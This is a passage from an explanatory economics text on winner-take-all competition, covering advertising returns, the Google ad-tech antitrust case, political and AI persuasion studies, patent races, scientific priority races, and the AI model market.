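The table converts these elasticities into values of m, assuming each comes from a brand with a 20% market share. It then shows what Red would get by outspending an otherwise equal rival.

| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Implied m | Red's share at 60 against 40 | Red's share at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate payoff | 0.80 | 1 | 60% | 91% |
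| Sethuraman and colleagues, long term | 0.24 | 0.3 | 53% | 67% |
| Sethuraman and colleagues, short term | 0.12 | 0.15 | 51.5% | 58.5% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50.1% | 51% |

The last column is the least reliable, since few brands in the data outspend a similar rival by ten to one. A low elasticity can also mean that advertising is only a small part of a brand's attraction. Jia and Skaperdas mention a version of the ratio formula that adds a fixed amount to each side's term, which could represent habit or taste. Suppose Red and Blue each have 90 units of attraction from loyal customers and gain one more for each unit spent on advertising. If Red spends 20 and Blue spends 10, Red gets only 52.4%. If Red spent 910 instead, it would get 91%, because its advertising would far outweigh the loyalty to both brands.

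Both versions imply that, within the normal range of budgets, a brand can let a rival outspend it. Suppose Red and Blue each spend £10 million on advertising, m is 0.15 and the whole market is worth £200 million in profit before advertising. If Red triples its budget, Blue's share falls from 50% to 46%, which costs it about £8 million. Matching Red would cost Blue an extra £20 million, so Blue does better to leave its budget alone. Red's increase was a mistake, because it spent an extra £20 million to gain about £8 million.

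Such mistakes seem to be common. Shapiro and colleagues estimated that more than 80% of the brands they studied would have made more money by advertising a little less. An advertising manager may be reluctant to report overspending to whoever sets the budget, but overspending is also very hard to detect.

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 large field experiments. Most of them reached millions of people, yet the typical confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. Returns are hard to measure because purchases vary enormously from person to person, while an advertisement costs so little per person that it needs only a tiny effect to pay for itself.

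For example, suppose customers spend $7 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $70, and half of each sale is profit. An advertising campaign that costs 14 cents a person breaks even if it raises average spending by 28 cents. If a million people see the advertisements and another million don't, the margin of error on the difference in their spending is about 19 cents. An estimate that the campaign exactly broke even would be consistent with anything from a 69% loss to a 69% profit on the advertiser's spending.

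### Why large markets can have few brands

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* explains why some large markets don't have room for many brands, even if advertising has such small effects. His argument applies where advertising makes customers think a product is better, so that they will pay more for it.

A television campaign costs about the same to make however many people buy the product. Improving a brand's reputation is worth more in a larger market because it applies to more sales. One company therefore spends more on advertising, and its competitors have to match it or settle for customers who care mainly about price. Newcomers have to spend more too, so the cost of entry rises with the market's size, and the extra sales pay for bigger campaigns instead of supporting more companies.

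The formula for equal rivals gives a similar result when m is above 1. If V is the profit available before advertising, each of n rivals has V(n − m(n − 1))/n² left after advertising. If each company needs a factory costing £1 million and m = 1, a market with V = £100 million can support ten companies, and a market a hundred times larger can support a hundred. At m = 1.25, both markets can support only four, because with five companies advertising would take all the profit and leave nothing to pay for the factories.

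Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Six of them, including salt and sugar, advertised little. Large markets for these products could support many small producers, although some had only a few. The other fourteen, including breakfast cereals and instant coffee, advertised heavily, and a few companies had a substantial share of sales in them even in the largest countries.

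Sutton's explanation and the measured elasticities, which imply that m is far below 1, can both be true if reputations are expensive to build and slow to fade. The elasticity studies mostly measure what happens when an established brand advertises somewhat more or less than usual. Sutton's argument concerns the cost of becoming an established brand, which may take many years of advertising. The comparison between industries is still weaker evidence than an experiment. Large companies also get better terms from supermarkets and have lower production costs, which could help explain why so few companies survive.

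Brands that are already well known in an area are hard to displace. Bronnenberg, Dhar and Dubé (2009) report in *Brand History, Geography, and the Persistence of Brand Shares* that the brand that entered an American city first often still has the larger share there, in some cases a century later. Folgers coffee started in San Francisco and Maxwell House in Tennessee, and neither took the whole country. Folgers has traditionally been strongest in the West, while Maxwell House did better in the East.

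### One slot, thousands of auctions

Advertisers buy much of the ad space on websites by auction. While a page is loading, software offers the empty slot to advertisers and sells it to the highest bidder, even if that bid is higher by only a fraction of a penny. The losers pay nothing, so the auction isn't a contest in the sense used in contest theory, but advertisers then use the slots they win to compete for customers.

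Over many auctions, the winner-take-all rule can produce a fairly even split because advertisers value different viewers differently. Suppose each advertiser bids what a viewer is worth to it. A viewer is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 10 pence to Blue, and any amount from 0 to 11 pence to Red. Red wins about 55% of the auctions. In 10,000 auctions, it will nearly always win between 5,300 and 5,600.

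If every viewer were worth 10 pence to Blue and 11 pence to Red, Red would win every auction until it ran out of money. Adding up many auctions therefore doesn't produce a proportionate split by itself. The weaker bidder also has to value some slots more highly than its rival does, so variation between viewers has the same effect here as luck does in a contest.

### The company that runs the auctions

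The market for auction software is much closer to winner-take-all because it has a strong network effect. Websites want to sell where there are many advertisers, and advertisers want to buy where there are many websites. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two parts of this market, the publisher ad servers that websites use to choose which advertisements to show and the ad exchanges that run the auctions.

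Google's ad server, DFP, had 91% to 93.5% of the worldwide market from 2018 to 2022, according to Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers. Google's ad exchange, AdX, was about nine times as large as the next one. Judge Brinkema found that having more advertisers made more publishers want to use Google's tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*.

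A website can use several exchanges but only one ad server for these advertisements, and a former Google executive said switching servers takes "an act of God". Google tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX, so a publisher that wanted full access to AdX's bidders had to use DFP. It also set rules that favoured AdX. One of them, Last Look, let AdX see the best competing bid before making its own. Another stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

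The Justice Department and the states that sued with it wanted Google to sell AdX. On 2 September 2026, Brinkema refused to order the sale, calling a breakup "neither realistic nor needed", according to The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. The government had to prove a significant causal connection between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly to win a breakup, and Brinkema found that it had not. Lawful advantages had also helped Google, including the many advertisers who use its buying tool, AdWords.

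She ordered Google to stop tying the products together and to drop the rules that favoured AdX. Google must also send AdX's bids to competing ad servers on the same terms as to DFP, and connect both products to Prebid, free software that lets a website collect bids from many exchanges at once. Publishers will be able to take their data with them if they leave. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that a monitor will check compliance for six years, rather than the fifteen the government requested.

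Opinions differ on how much this will achieve. The Department of Justice (2026) called it "substantial relief". Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that it changes very little for Google's monopolies. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission believes only the sale of part of Google's services would end the same conduct.

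The order weakens one cause of the lopsided market, because a publisher will be able to leave DFP without losing AdX's bidders. The government's expert estimated that ending the minimum-price rule alone would cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%, close to what its competitors charge. But changing ad servers will still take a lot of work, and Google will still have more advertisers than anyone else.

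None of this had taken effect by mid-November 2026. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported that the two sides were still working on the final judgment, and the changes are due to begin 60 days after the court enters that judgment. *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in October they disagreed mainly about how long Google should have to comply and who should check that it does. Google also plans to appeal the original ruling.

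### Votes and offices

Political advertising, like commercial advertising, usually has small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports experiments with about 34,000 people on 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential election. Seeing one advertisement changed support for a candidate by about 0.7 percentage points on average. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combines 49 field experiments. Its best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election.

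Both sides' messages may partly cancel out in these elections, so a campaign that stopped advertising while its opponent continued might lose more than these averages suggest. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) found some evidence for this in *Political Advertising and Election Results*. Where a party's lead in advertising was one standard deviation larger, its vote margin shifted in its favour by about half a percentage point.

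A plurality rule gives the whole office to the candidate with the most votes, so an extra half a point can decide a close race but makes no difference to a candidate who is already ten points ahead. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

Under the plurality rule, the candidate with the most votes wins outright, however small the margin, but campaigns spend money without knowing how close the result will be. Suppose that outspending an equally popular opponent by two to one gains a campaign half a percentage point of the vote. If other events typically move its vote share by two points in either direction, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. This is less than the 67% it would get if the payoff were proportionate to spending. If other events typically move its share by only half a point, its chance rises to 84%. Money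 therefore matters most when the candidates are about equally popular and other events have little effect on the vote.

Plurality elections also change where campaigns spend. In Friedman's model, a company's advertising in each area is proportional to its sales there. *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning* (Brams and Davis, 1974) showed that when each American state gives all its electoral votes to one candidate, campaigns should spend more than proportionately in large states. If the race is equally close in every state, a state with four times as many electoral votes should get eight times as much money. In practice, the race is closer in some states than in others, and campaigns spend most of their money in the few that either side could win.

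Parliamentary elections held district by district are less winner-take-all than elections for a single office, because each party wins some districts. *The Law of the Cubic Proportion in Election Results* (Kendall and Stuart, 1950) described how the ratio of the two main parties' seats in British elections was roughly the cube of the ratio of their votes, which is the ratio formula with m = 3. Under this pattern, a party with 51% of the vote would get 53% of the seats, and one with 55% would get 65%. Later elections have often departed from it. In 2024, Labour won 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote because its opponents' votes were divided.

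Under proportional representation, a party with 34% of the vote gets about 34% of the seats. It may still control the government, but usually only by sharing power with other parties.

### Persuasion by AI

These results mostly concern advertisements and brief contacts, but AI systems can now hold long conversations with large numbers of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared such systems with several groups of human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

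In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that had chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

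| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's additional effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Before a second attempt, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This raised their effect to 9.7 points, but the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

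The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were true. Returns diminished here too, as the unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the restricted one but had less than one and a half times the effect.

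In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

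The AI was more persuasive than the best humans tested, but that alone doesn't imply that AI will take over public opinion. Each conversation had only one persuader, who argued for the proposal, so the experiments don't show what happens when both sides use AI on the same voters. The experiments also paid participants, whereas a campaign has to find voters willing to chat about policy for 15 minutes. Suppose a campaign persuaded 5% of voters to do this, and each point of agreement became a point of support at the polls, which is probably generous. The campaign would gain about 0.6 percentage points if they voted immediately and about 0.1 points if they voted months later.

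Under proportional representation, gains of this size would add a few seats at most. In a close election for a single office, a gain of 0.6 points could decide the winner, but only if the other side didn't have a similar system. Repeated conversations might have larger or longer-lasting effects, but the experiments didn't test this.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and campaign groups compete with richer organisations. They also describe how it could concentrate power even if every campaign had equal access. A company that controls the best systems could decide which positions those systems will argue for, and so favour one side in many contests at once.

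## Intellectual property: patent races and being first

An inventor who files first can win all the rights to an invention, just as a candidate who is one vote ahead wins the whole office. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone. Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat the same day, giving notice that Gray intended to patent a telephone of his own. Bell got the patent and is much better known today than Gray.

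Being first can be worth everything or nothing, depending on the legal right involved. Two people who independently write the same tune or discover the same recipe are in a very different position from two inventors racing for a patent.

### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

Suppose Red and Blue develop the same product without knowing about each other. Red finishes on Monday and Blue on Thursday. The product would earn 100 for a single seller, or 35 for each of two competing sellers.

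A patent lets its owner stop anyone else from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years from filing. If Red files first, it can stop Blue even if Blue came up with the same invention independently. Red gets 100 and Blue gets nothing, so the winner's advantage (W) is 1.

Until March 2013, American law favoured the first person to invent rather than the first to file. Thompson and Kuhn (2017) explain in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* that the first to file nearly always won anyway. In the 2007 fiscal year, only seven disputes ended with the patent going to someone who had filed second but invented first.

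Copyright covers the words, notes, pictures or code that someone creates, but not the idea behind them. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that a person who somehow composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" again, without knowing the original, would be an author too. Such coincidences are rare, but many people work on the same idea. In 1998, two studios released films less than two months apart about an object from space heading for Earth, and both were hits. Under copyright, customers decide how to divide a market like this, although they may still give most of it to one seller.

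The law protects a trade secret, such as a recipe or a manufacturing process, against theft and breach of confidence, but not against a rival who discovers it independently or works it out by taking a product apart. If Red and Blue both kept their discovery secret, they would earn 35 each and W would be 0. However, relying on secrecy is risky for Red because Blue might patent the invention. Many countries let a firm that was already using an invention continue after someone else patents it, but that firm can't stop the patent's owner from competing.

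### The simplest patent race

Around 1980, Glenn Loury, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published models in which firms spend money on research to raise their chance of making a discovery first. The exact time at which each firm succeeds is random.

Suppose Red has a success rate of 0.3 a year and Blue has a rate of 0.2. As long as nobody has succeeded yet, Red's chance of succeeding on any given day is then 0.3/365, and Blue's is 0.2/365. The probability that neither has succeeded after t years is exp(−0.5t). Adding up Red's chances over all future days gives

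Red's chance of being first = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%

Blue's chance of being first is 40%. With both working, the invention takes 1/0.5 = 2 years on average, compared with 3.3 years if Red worked alone and 5 years if Blue did.

The race has only one winner, but each firm's expected winnings are proportional to its success rate. If that rate is proportional to spending, the ratio formula applies with m = 1. If doubling a research budget raises the success rate by only 50%, because researchers get in each other's way or try the best ideas first, m is about 0.6.

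Baye and Hoppe (2003) showed in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* that a patent race of this kind has the same strategic structure as one of Tullock's lobbying contests, so results about spending and dissipation carry over from one to the other. The main complication is that a patent race also determines when the prize arrives. If the interest rate is 5%, Red's prospects are worth 0.3/(0.05 + 0.5), or 54.5% of the patent's value, and Blue's are worth 36.4%. The remaining 9.1% is lost to waiting. The interest rate enters the formula as a fixed number added to the denominator, as the possibility of a draw does.

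Research spending therefore brings the invention forward, a benefit that lobbying usually lacks. Suppose the patent is worth £100 million, the interest rate is 5%, and each £1 million that a firm invests at the start adds 0.01 a year to its success rate. In equilibrium, two firms invest about £25 million each, and the invention arrives after two years on average. A single firm that owned both laboratories would invest only £17 million in total, and the invention would take 5.8 years on average.

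The race costs an extra £32 million and brings the invention nearly four years sooner. If the patent's owner collects the invention's whole value, the time saved is not worth the extra cost to society. Society benefits from the race if the invention's total value is more than about £244 million, including the £100 million that goes to the owner.

In Loury's model, firms pay for their research at the start, as they do here, and each invests less when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde assumed instead that firms pay every year until somebody wins. They found that each firm then spends more per year when it has more rivals, partly because it expects to pay for a shorter time.

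In all of these models, a firm gets no closer to the discovery over time. After ten years of failure, its chance of succeeding tomorrow is the same as it was on the first day. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues observed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is hardly a race, because no firm can pull ahead.

### When a small lead ends the race

In Fudenberg and colleagues' first model, published in 1983, a firm's success rate rises with experience, so a firm with a tiny head start can drive its rival out immediately. They called this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small amount.

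A simplified example shows why. Suppose a patent is worth £100 million and research costs each firm £30 million a year. Each firm needs a year of preparation before it can succeed, and then has a success rate of 0.5 a year. A firm working alone would take three years on average and make an expected profit of £10 million. If two firms both kept researching until one won, each would have about a 50% chance of winning but spend £60 million on average, so each would expect to lose £10 million.

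Red starts one day before Blue. After about four months, Red has paid for enough of its preparation that it can expect to break even from then on, even if Blue never leaves. Red will certainly stay after that. Blue is a day behind and would still expect a small loss from staying, so it should leave. Both firms can foresee this from the start, so Blue drops out at once, even though it would have a 49.9% chance of winning if both stayed.

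Blue's difficulty is that it can never become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues show that competition can return if a follower is able to leapfrog the leader, as it can when research has several stages. Suppose the year of preparation is replaced by a search for a preliminary discovery, which a firm makes at an average rate of one a year while it is searching. The search still takes one year on average, but either firm might now finish first. The firm that does can expect £40 million from carrying on alone, because its rival would lose money by staying and therefore leaves. Before either makes the discovery, each has an even chance of being first and expects to spend £15 million on the search. Each therefore expects a profit of £5 million, so both compete and the one-day head start no longer matters.

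Secrecy can have a similar effect. If Red sees Blue's progress only after a delay, Blue may be able to catch up before Red responds. As the delay gets shorter, the model returns to the case where a tiny lead is enough.

A firm that starts behind can also win if it has other advantages. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) studied two firms that may differ in how much they value the prize, how patient they are, how efficiently they make progress and how far they have to go. These factors together determine who wins, and the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added chance to the model and found that the leader tried harder than the follower, and that effort increased as the gap between them closed.

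People in laboratory experiments give up less readily. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the 1987 model on 36 people. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that average effort was highest when players were tied, which fits the theory better. A manager who has to justify a research budget every year might give up sooner than a laboratory volunteer, but there is little direct evidence because companies rarely announce that they have abandoned a race.

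### What the loser of a patent race gets

Rival firms' inventions usually overlap only in part, although most models assume that the firms are racing towards one indivisible invention. A patent application contains a list of claims, each describing something the applicant wants to own. Nicholas Woodman, the founder of the camera company GoPro, made 47 claims in an application for a wrist-worn camera harness. The examiner rejected many of them because a 1982 patent already covered what they described. Woodman dropped those claims and still got a patent with the remaining 17.

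The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so two firms can apply for the same invention, each believing it is first. To find these patent races, Thompson and Kuhn looked for applications in which an examiner had rejected claims because of another application filed less than 18 months earlier. By this measure, 10–11% of patents were in a race.

In 67% of these races, the loser still got a patent, though a narrower one. In 2005, for example, two pacemaker companies filed applications eight months apart on techniques for identifying events in the heart. The second company lost some of its claims, but both received patents. Losers abandoned their applications about a third of the time, compared with 12–18% for winners.

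To measure what winning is worth, Thompson and Kuhn compared firms that had filed within six months of each other. Luck seems to mostly decide such close races, since the win-loss records of the hundred firms with the most patents looked much like coin tosses. Winners were 11% more likely than losers to do follow-on research and did 14% more of it, judging by how often their later patents cited the original one. Winners' later work also stayed closer to the original invention. Losers tended to move to neighbouring areas, which suggests they were inventing around the winner's patent.

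Thompson and Kuhn found no effect of winning a patent race on a firm's total research spending or profits, probably because large firms win and lose many races. In *Beyond the finish line*, Hong (2024) argues that losing leads a firm to innovate more than winning does, because of its managers' concerns. Both could be right, since a firm that loses one race might do less research on that project and more on others.

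These results probably understate the value of winning. They leave out races in which the follower gave up before filing, as ε-preemption predicts followers will. The comparison of follow-on research also leaves out losers who abandoned their applications.

The value of being first probably also varies by industry. In 2005, 15.7% of computer patents were in races, compared with only 4.9% of biotechnology patents. Thompson and Kuhn suggest that in fields where patents are easier to enforce, firms may avoid races they might lose. A software company can often write different code to do the same job, whereas a drug company can't sell a molecule that its rival has patented.

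### How much a patent is worth

A few inventions are worth far more than the rest, so whoever wins most of the races may not earn most of the money. In 2000, F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations. The most valuable 10% accounted for 48% to 93% of total returns, depending on the data set.

Suppose Red has a 60% chance of winning each of ten patent races. Nine of the patents are worth £1 million each and one is worth £91 million. Red wins £60 million on average, but has a 40% chance of losing the £91 million patent and ending with £9 million or less. Entering many contests makes a firm's total winnings more predictable only if no single prize is much larger than the others. Unequal prizes also make the average result for losers in Thompson and Kuhn's data a limited guide to races for the most valuable patents.

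Even a valuable patent may not keep imitators away. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner found that imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it. Rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years. Patents raised the cost of imitation much more for drugs than for electronics or machinery.

Firms may prefer to come second if copying is cheap enough. Suppose the product that earns 100 for one seller, or 35 for each of two, costs 30 to develop and 10 to copy. The developer makes 5 and the copier makes 25, so each firm would rather wait for the other to go first. A patent that raised the cost of copying above 35 would keep the copier out. The developer would then make 70, so both firms would want to be first. In Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel's *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*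 (2014), firms can either race to be first or wait for each other, and waiting is more likely when demand is uncertain.

A patent's owner may also have to defend it in court. Mark Lemley and Carl Shapiro noted in 2005 that courts find about half of all fully litigated patents invalid, though very few patents get that far. If Red's patent has a 50% chance of surviving, Red can expect 67.5 before legal costs, the average of 100 if the patent survives and 35 if it doesn't. Blue can expect 17.5, about a quarter as much, so W falls from 1 to 0.74.

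Rivals facing such odds often settle. Western Union, which owned the rights to telephone inventions by Gray and Thomas Edison, fought Bell's company until 1879. It then agreed to leave the telephone business in return for 20% of Bell's telephone rental income for 17 years. In industries where each product uses many patents, firms often exchange licences instead. A firm that has lost one race may then be able to use the invention by licensing patents it won in other races.

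A firm that expects to lose a patent race can also publish what it has found before the leader files, because a patent office won't grant a patent on something that is already public. *Publish or Perish*, a law review article, criticises economists for assuming that the loser quietly drops out. In the example above, if publishing blocked Red's patent, Blue would earn 35 instead of nothing and Red would earn 35 instead of 100.

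### Credit for scientific discoveries

Scientists often describe publication as a winner-take-all race too, but they compete for credit rather than a legal monopoly. The second team can still publish, and other scientists can divide the credit however they like.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how rewards are divided between winning and losing teams in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Teams often work on the same problem, and there is usually one right answer. Before publishing a protein's structure, a team must deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps it hidden until the paper comes out. If two teams have both deposited the same structure before either becomes public, neither can have copied the other's finished work. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999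 and 2017 and counted the first team to have its structure released as the winner.

In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its data on an enzyme complex seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure one week earlier and published two months earlier. Irvine's winning paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

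Losing papers were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published. They were about 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, and they received 21% fewer citations. The loser therefore got about 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so W was only 0.21.

Chance didn't decide every race, and winners came from the top 50 universities somewhat more often than losers did (28% against 22%). Adjusting for this and other differences between the teams barely changed the results.

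Most of the loser's penalty came from journal editors and reviewers. A top journal either accepts a paper or rejects it, and those in Hill and Stein's study seem to have rarely accepted one from a team that had already lost the race when it submitted. Readers divided their attention much more evenly. Among papers in the same journal, the loser's received only about 4% fewer citations.

Reputation also mattered. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65% of the citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%, fewer than the loser.

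Losing a race can harm a young scientist's career more than the split of credit for one paper suggests. In the five years after a race, papers by scientists on the losing team received 20% fewer citations than those by scientists on the winning team, not counting the papers from the race itself. Among scientists early in their careers, the difference was 34%, and those on losing teams were also 12% less likely to publish anything in the life sciences during that time.

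Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten after depositing. They tended to add more structures and say more about what the protein does, which made up for some of the credit they had lost. They were working around the winner's result, much as companies invent around a rival's patent.

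### Rushing to publish

Scientists expect losing to be much worse than it is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists and compared their answers with the database.

| | Scientists' average estimate | Protein Data Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a losing paper gets published | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

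Only 9% of the scientists contacted replied, and those who worry about losing races may have been more likely to answer. Still, the gaps are large, and scientists decide when to publish based on what they believe.

Suppose another month of work would make a paper 3% more valuable to its authors, but a rival has a 10% chance of publishing during that month. If coming second costs 21% of the paper's value, the expected loss from waiting is 2.1%, so the authors should do the extra work. If they believe coming second costs 59%, the expected loss is 5.9% and they should publish now.

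Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, found evidence of this kind of rushing. Proteins that looked more important at the outset attracted more competition, and teams determined their structures faster and less carefully. This is visible because the database reports each structure's quality, including the resolution of the X-ray data and how well the proposed model fits them (Kellogg Insight, 2025).

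The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition was at least part of the cause, although important proteins might also be harder to study. The same prize that leads several teams to work on an important problem can therefore make the first published answer less reliable.

Some journals now consider a paper for a limited period after a rival has published the same result. This reduces W and makes it safer to spend longer on a project. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* tested the idea in a simulation of competing scientists. When only the first result earned much credit, the scientists came to use smaller samples, and giving more credit to the second result reduced this effect. Requiring more work to start each study also helped, because it discouraged scientists from doing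 many quick ones. Faster decisions by journals could have the opposite effect.

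## The market for AI models so far

A company that builds the best AI model gets no right to exclude its rivals, unlike the winner of a patent race. Rivals can release a better model the following month, and they have done so repeatedly since 2024.

### How long the best model stays best

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than fifty tests into a single score for each AI model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader kept it for about seven weeks.

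These figures are for models rather than companies, and a company's new model often beats its own previous one. OpenAI's o1-mini set a record in September 2024, and o1 beat it in December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't pass o1 until the end of March 2025, according to Epoch AI, so OpenAI led for more than six months with two models. Globaia, which publishes charts based on Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the lead passed from one company to another, or about once every three months since GPT-4 lost the lead.

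The leads have also been small. ProPakistani reported that in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. A later table from Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, with an uncertainty of about ten points around each score, so the scores don't show which model was better. By late November, the two companies' best public models were tied at about 174, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

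A rival index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a similar pattern. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place from Anthropic in late October 2026 and lost it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026). Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tie at 62 when Fable 5.2 runs one setting lower.

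Only a few companies take turns in the lead. Every model to lead Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch.

### Revenue

The company with the best model hasn't always had the most sales. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates, which are their recent revenues extrapolated to a full year.

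| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $20 billion (company) | $9 billion (company) | 31% |
| April 2026 | $24 billion (company) | over $30 billion (company) | about 56% |
| July–August 2026 | over $40 billion (unnamed sources) | $65 billion (unnamed sources) | about 62% |
| September–October 2026 | about $50 billion (press reports) | $81 billion (company) | about 62% |

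OpenAI's figure for 2025 comes from its chief financial officer, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Surpasses $40B Revenue Run Rate*. The April figures are from 余's *AI產業版圖洗牌？*, which reports that OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month. The $65 billion figure is from You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). The $81 billion figure comes from a filing with the US securities regulator, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

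The shares are rough because OpenAI and Anthropic calculate run rates differently. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* puts OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion and reports that investors had estimated it at $70 billion by applying Anthropic's method. Google is missing from the comparison because it sells much of its AI as part of other products.

Anthropic's accounts are more reliable than run rates and show the same rise. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* puts the company's revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports another $16.8 billion in the third quarter, though quarterly growth had slowed to 45%.

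Anthropic seems to have overtaken OpenAI by April 2026, although its models had not topped Epoch's index in more than a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 157.9, compared with 155.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Customers were apparently paying for something that the index measures poorly. Anthropic had focused on training its models to write software, which won it many business customers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

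### What customers choose

The most detailed study of demand is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). They used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one interface. They found frequent turnover among the leading models and their makers, and no model dominated every kind of use. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they may switch more than most customers.

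Some models in the study are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, while customers can use the closed models only through the developer or its partners. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same measured intelligence. Yet according to a passage quoted in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, open models consistently processed less than 30% of the tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. If open models processed a full 30% of the tokens and charged a tenth as much as closed ones, they would collect only about 4% of the money.

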